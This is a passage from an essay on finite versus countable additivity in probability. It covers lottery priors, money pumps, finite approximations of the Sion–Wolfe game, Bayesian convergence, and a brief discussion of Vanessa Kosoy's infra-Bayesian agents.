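This is above 1/2 only if $n$ is at most 19. A draw of 19 gives a credence of about 0.66, a draw of 20 about 0.49, and a draw of 40 about one in a million. If $H$ is false, the chance of drawing a number up to 19 is 0.0019 percent. The conclusion is no longer foregone, and the draw almost always favors the true hypothesis.

The betting losses disappear too. An opponent who buys a ticket on $H$ for 51 cents can sell it back for 99 cents only if the number is 13 or lower. If $H$ is false, the number is almost never that low and the opponent is left with a worthless ticket, so the opponent loses about 1.5 cents on average. The agent also has reason to look before choosing between 30 dollars and the 100-dollar ticket against $H$. Looking first is worth about 65 dollars, the same as in Stinchcombe's enlarged state space, while choosing without looking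 is worth 50.

Liu gives a variant of another money pump, which Ernest Adams published in 1962. With the same prior, bet $n$ pays the agent $2^{-(n+1)}$ dollars for certain but costs it, say, 60 cents if $n$ comes up. With infinitely many tickets, the agent finds every bet favourable, but together the bets pay 50 cents and cost 60. With a million tickets, the agent refuses every bet after the 19th, because each number now has an extra chance of one in two million and the later payments are too small to cover the risk. It then loses about 10 cents half the time and gains about 50 cents the other half.

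A larger lottery makes the agent less likely to be misled if $H$ is false. With a billion tickets, only numbers up to 29 favour $H$, and the chance of drawing one of them if $H$ is false is about 3 in 100 million. For any particular number, though, the credence in $H$ approaches 1 as the lottery grows. After a draw of 14, it is 98.4 percent with a million tickets and 99.998 percent with a billion. In the infinite lottery, the credence is 1 after every draw, and there are none of the large numbers that count against $H$ in a finite lottery and almost always come up there when $H$ is false. The critic is right about this case and about the box game, where the guesser has no advantage with any finite number of boxes.

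### A game whose finite versions disagree

The zero-sum game that Sion and Wolfe published in 1957 behaves differently. Player 1 picks a number $x$ and player 2 picks a number $y$, both from 0 to 1, and player 1 receives

$$K(x,y)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,1 & \text{if } y<x \text{ or } y>x+\tfrac12,\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } y=x \text{ or } y=x+\tfrac12,\\ -1 & \text{if } x<y<x+\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The players are like two generals who each divide an army between two battlefields. Player 1 sends a fraction $x$ of the army to the first and the rest to the second. Player 2 does the same with $y$, but already has an extra half army at the second battlefield. Player 1 needs to win on only one battlefield.

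Player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of 1/3, and no more, by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 3/7, and no lower, by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. These two payoffs differ, so the game has no value.

In *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) restrict both players to multiples of $1/n$. Each restricted game has a value, by von Neumann's theorem. If $n$ is odd, however, no two multiples of $1/n$ differ by exactly 1/2, so one of the two ways to draw disappears. A modeller can accept this or adjust the payoffs slightly to restore the draw. The values are as follows:

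| Number of steps $n$ | Payoff rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Original | 2/5 |
| Odd | Original | 3/7 |
| Odd | Draw restored evenly | 2/5 |
| Odd | Draw restored in player 2's favour | 1/3 |
| Odd | Draw restored in player 1's favour | 1/2 |

Except on the smallest grids, these values do not depend on $n$. Under the original rule, the game's value is 2/5 with a million steps and 3/7 with a million and one. The last value in the table falls outside the range between the infinite game's two guarantee levels. Aspect and Ewerhart conclude that "caution is required when using finite approximations to predict equilibrium play".

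The values differ because each player wants to be just below 1/2 but closer to it than the other. Suppose $n$ is even and only player 1 has to use the grid. Player 2 can then choose a number between 1/2 and the grid point below it, and the value is 1/3. If only player 2 has to use the grid, player 1 has this advantage and the value is 3/7.

The optimal strategies do not converge to an equilibrium either. When both players use a grid with an even number of steps, each gives probability 1/5 to the point one step below 1/2. As the grid becomes finer, that point approaches 1/2, and in the usual sense of a limit its probability moves to 1/2 itself. Player 1 could then get 3/5 against player 2's limiting strategy by always choosing 0.

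The critic can point out that the game lacks a value only when player 2's head start is exactly half an army, and no one knows the size of an army that exactly. But Aspect and Ewerhart show that the infinite game has the value 1/3 if the head start is slightly larger and 1/2 if it is slightly smaller. A change from 0.4999 to 0.5001 therefore reduces the value from 1/2 to 1/3, and someone who knows only that the head start rounds to 0.50 cannot tell which value the game has. The finite games share this sensitivity to small details, although the missing value is an artefact of the infinite model.

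### Long finite records

The critic's objection also bears on Belot's complaint that Bayesians must be certain of converging to the truth. Huttegger replies in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that nobody observes an infinite sequence of tosses. Such sequences are "artifacts of an idealization", useful because they approximate long finite records when the number of observations has no fixed limit.

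For the open-minded priors in Belot's argument, every finite record has some continuations on which the agent converges to the truth and others on which it fails, so no finite amount of data can show which kind of sequence the agent is observing. Huttegger therefore uses a framework that Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1948, which treats two events as the same if they differ only by an event of probability zero. This removes individual sequences from the theory, along with the set on which the agent fails, so convergence holds without exception. Huttegger admits that this might seem to hide the failures even further, but answers that it follows from a general policy of ignoring distinctions that finite observation can't detect.

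The finite reading gives definite numbers. For example, by its own prior, the agent that could keep changing its mind forever about $R$ (the hypothesis that the coin eventually lands only tails) has about a 0.06 percent chance of favoring the wrong answer after 20 tosses. This is more useful than certainty about the infinite limit, and it allows that the agent may be wrong.

An event can have prior probability zero and still be strongly supported by finite data. If an agent is sure its coin has a one-third chance of heads, Kolmogorov's framework treats a long-run frequency of 2/3 as impossible, although a million tosses with two-thirds heads would convince almost anyone else that the agent is wrong. Huttegger notes that the framework depends on the prior and magnifies disagreements between agents. In the later *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, he concedes that standard probability theory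 cannot adequately express the idea that finite evidence can never reach some hypotheses. His alternative uses a richer number system. He explained in a talk that, in this system, an agent expects to converge only on hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate.

Reading the theorems this way also weakens the case for countable additivity. According to Howson, de Finetti thought finite additivity already supports strong enough versions of the theorems about repeated trials. If only forecasts about finite records matter, the choice between finite and countable additivity makes no difference.

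### Which idealizations to accept

The fact that real reasoners are finite doesn't by itself determine which assumptions a model may contain, because the standard model already gives its agent unlimited deductive ability. De Finetti's followers object that no agent can accept infinitely many bets. Liu calls it "quite a double standard" to raise this objection while assuming that the agent can draw every logical consequence of its beliefs.

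Liu's alternative is *conceptual realism*, an idea he developed with Haim Gaifman. An idealization is acceptable if the theorist, and not merely some imaginary super-agent, can conceive of what it involves. Logical omniscience meets this standard because people know what it is to draw one inference, and can conceive of an agent that never runs out of time or memory to draw the next. For Liu, non-measurable events do not meet it, because nobody has an intuitive grasp of what it would be to consider them when making a decision. The Banach–Tarski paradox shows how badly geometric intuition fails for such sets.

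This test separates cases that the critic treats alike. It excludes Hart's strategy for the box game, which requires the guesser to know representatives that no rule can specify, but allows Wald's game and the die with infinitely many faces, which need only whole numbers and ordinary formulas. But the test is vague. Liu concedes that the line between realism and idealism depends on the model's purpose and the theorist's taste, and someone who finds Dorr's lamp easy to imagine will draw it elsewhere. He advises assuming countable additivity by default and weakening it only when a problem calls for that.

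In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild proposes a sharper test: whether a computer with unlimited time and memory could calculate the agent's credences to any desired accuracy. His main theorem is that no computer can do this for a merely finitely additive probability function if countably many basic events generate all the others. In the fair lottery, for example, the computer might receive a set as an endless list of facts (1 is in the set, 2 is in the set, and so on). It has to output an approximate probability after reading some finite number of entries, $m$. At that point the set could still be all the whole numbers, which has probability 1, or only those up to $m$, which has probability 0, so no output would be accurate for both. Lopez-Wild concludes that real agents with coherent credences must have countably additive ones.

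That conclusion depends on the endless list. A machine that receives the finite description "multiples of 7" can calculate the fair lottery's probability, 1/7, at once. A short program can do the same for every set of numbers that follows a repeating pattern with finitely many exceptions, and these sets are closed under complements and finite unions. A finite reasoner can therefore hold a version of de Finetti's belief that covers these sets, though not every set of numbers.

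### Wrong answers in finite samples

Some failures do not require an infinite record. *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity* (Juhl and Kelly 1994) describes a coherent agent that keeps an open mind about a simple universal hypothesis until the data refute it, but fails to find the truth on uncountably many sequences. A trivial method that accepts the hypothesis until a counterexample appears succeeds on all of them. The agent is still certain that it will succeed, because it gives its failures probability zero. Juhl and Kelly point out that this guarantee depends on countable additivity, which makes the axiom a substantive assumption about the world and not just a convenience.

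It is easy to construct such an agent. Let the hypothesis be that every even-numbered toss lands tails, and let the agent consider two possibilities equally likely:

- The hypothesis is true, and the odd-numbered tosses are fair.
- The hypothesis is false. Even-numbered tosses land heads a tenth of the time, and odd-numbered tosses three-quarters of the time.

Suppose the hypothesis is true but the odd-numbered tosses land heads three-quarters of the time, a combination the agent has not allowed for. After 2,000 tosses, the even-numbered ones have reduced the odds on the second possibility by a factor of $0.9^{1000}$, but the odd-numbered ones have raised them by the larger factor $1.5^{750}\times 0.5^{250}$. The agent now thinks the true hypothesis is about 100 billion times less likely than the false alternative, even though it has seen no counterexamples.

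A merely finitely additive agent with the same forecasts could doubt its own success, but it would be just as wrong after 2,000 tosses. Neither changing the additivity axiom nor limiting the experiment to finitely many tosses fixes the prior.

The AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy separates a technical problem from a real one in a similar example. Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian* agents use a set of probability functions and choose the policy with the best worst-case expected utility. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked what an agent would lose if it averaged over the set instead. Kosoy answered that it is unclear what such an average means in an infinite-dimensional space, but called this "more of a technicality". The real problem is that averaging produces an ordinary prior, whose guarantees generally cover only environments that match something in it. If the prior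 contains the truth about the even-numbered bits of a sequence but nothing correct about the odd-numbered ones, the agent can fail to learn either.

The agent with two possibilities supports Kosoy's sorting, because it still learns the wrong thing even though averaging two probability functions raises no mathematical difficulty. An infra-Bayesian agent could instead leave the behaviour of the odd-numbered tosses open. If the true process was in the set of processes it allowed, it would be guaranteed at least the worst-case utility for that set, but no more.

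A failure in the infinite case can also become very slow learning in a finite one. By Freedman's theorem for ordinary dice, capping the number of faces makes the infinite die's inconsistent posteriors consistent, but convergence can take a very long time. Suppose the simplified prior stays the same, but the die has 40 faces and the true distribution is the version truncated at 40. Once a 40 has come up, the agent has only two candidates left, the true distribution and the false one it converged to in the infinite case. The true distribution starts with a weight of about $e^{-2^{40}}$, and each draw improves its odds by a factor of about 9 on average. It overtakes the false distribution after roughly 500 billion draws, which would take about 16,000 years at one draw a second.
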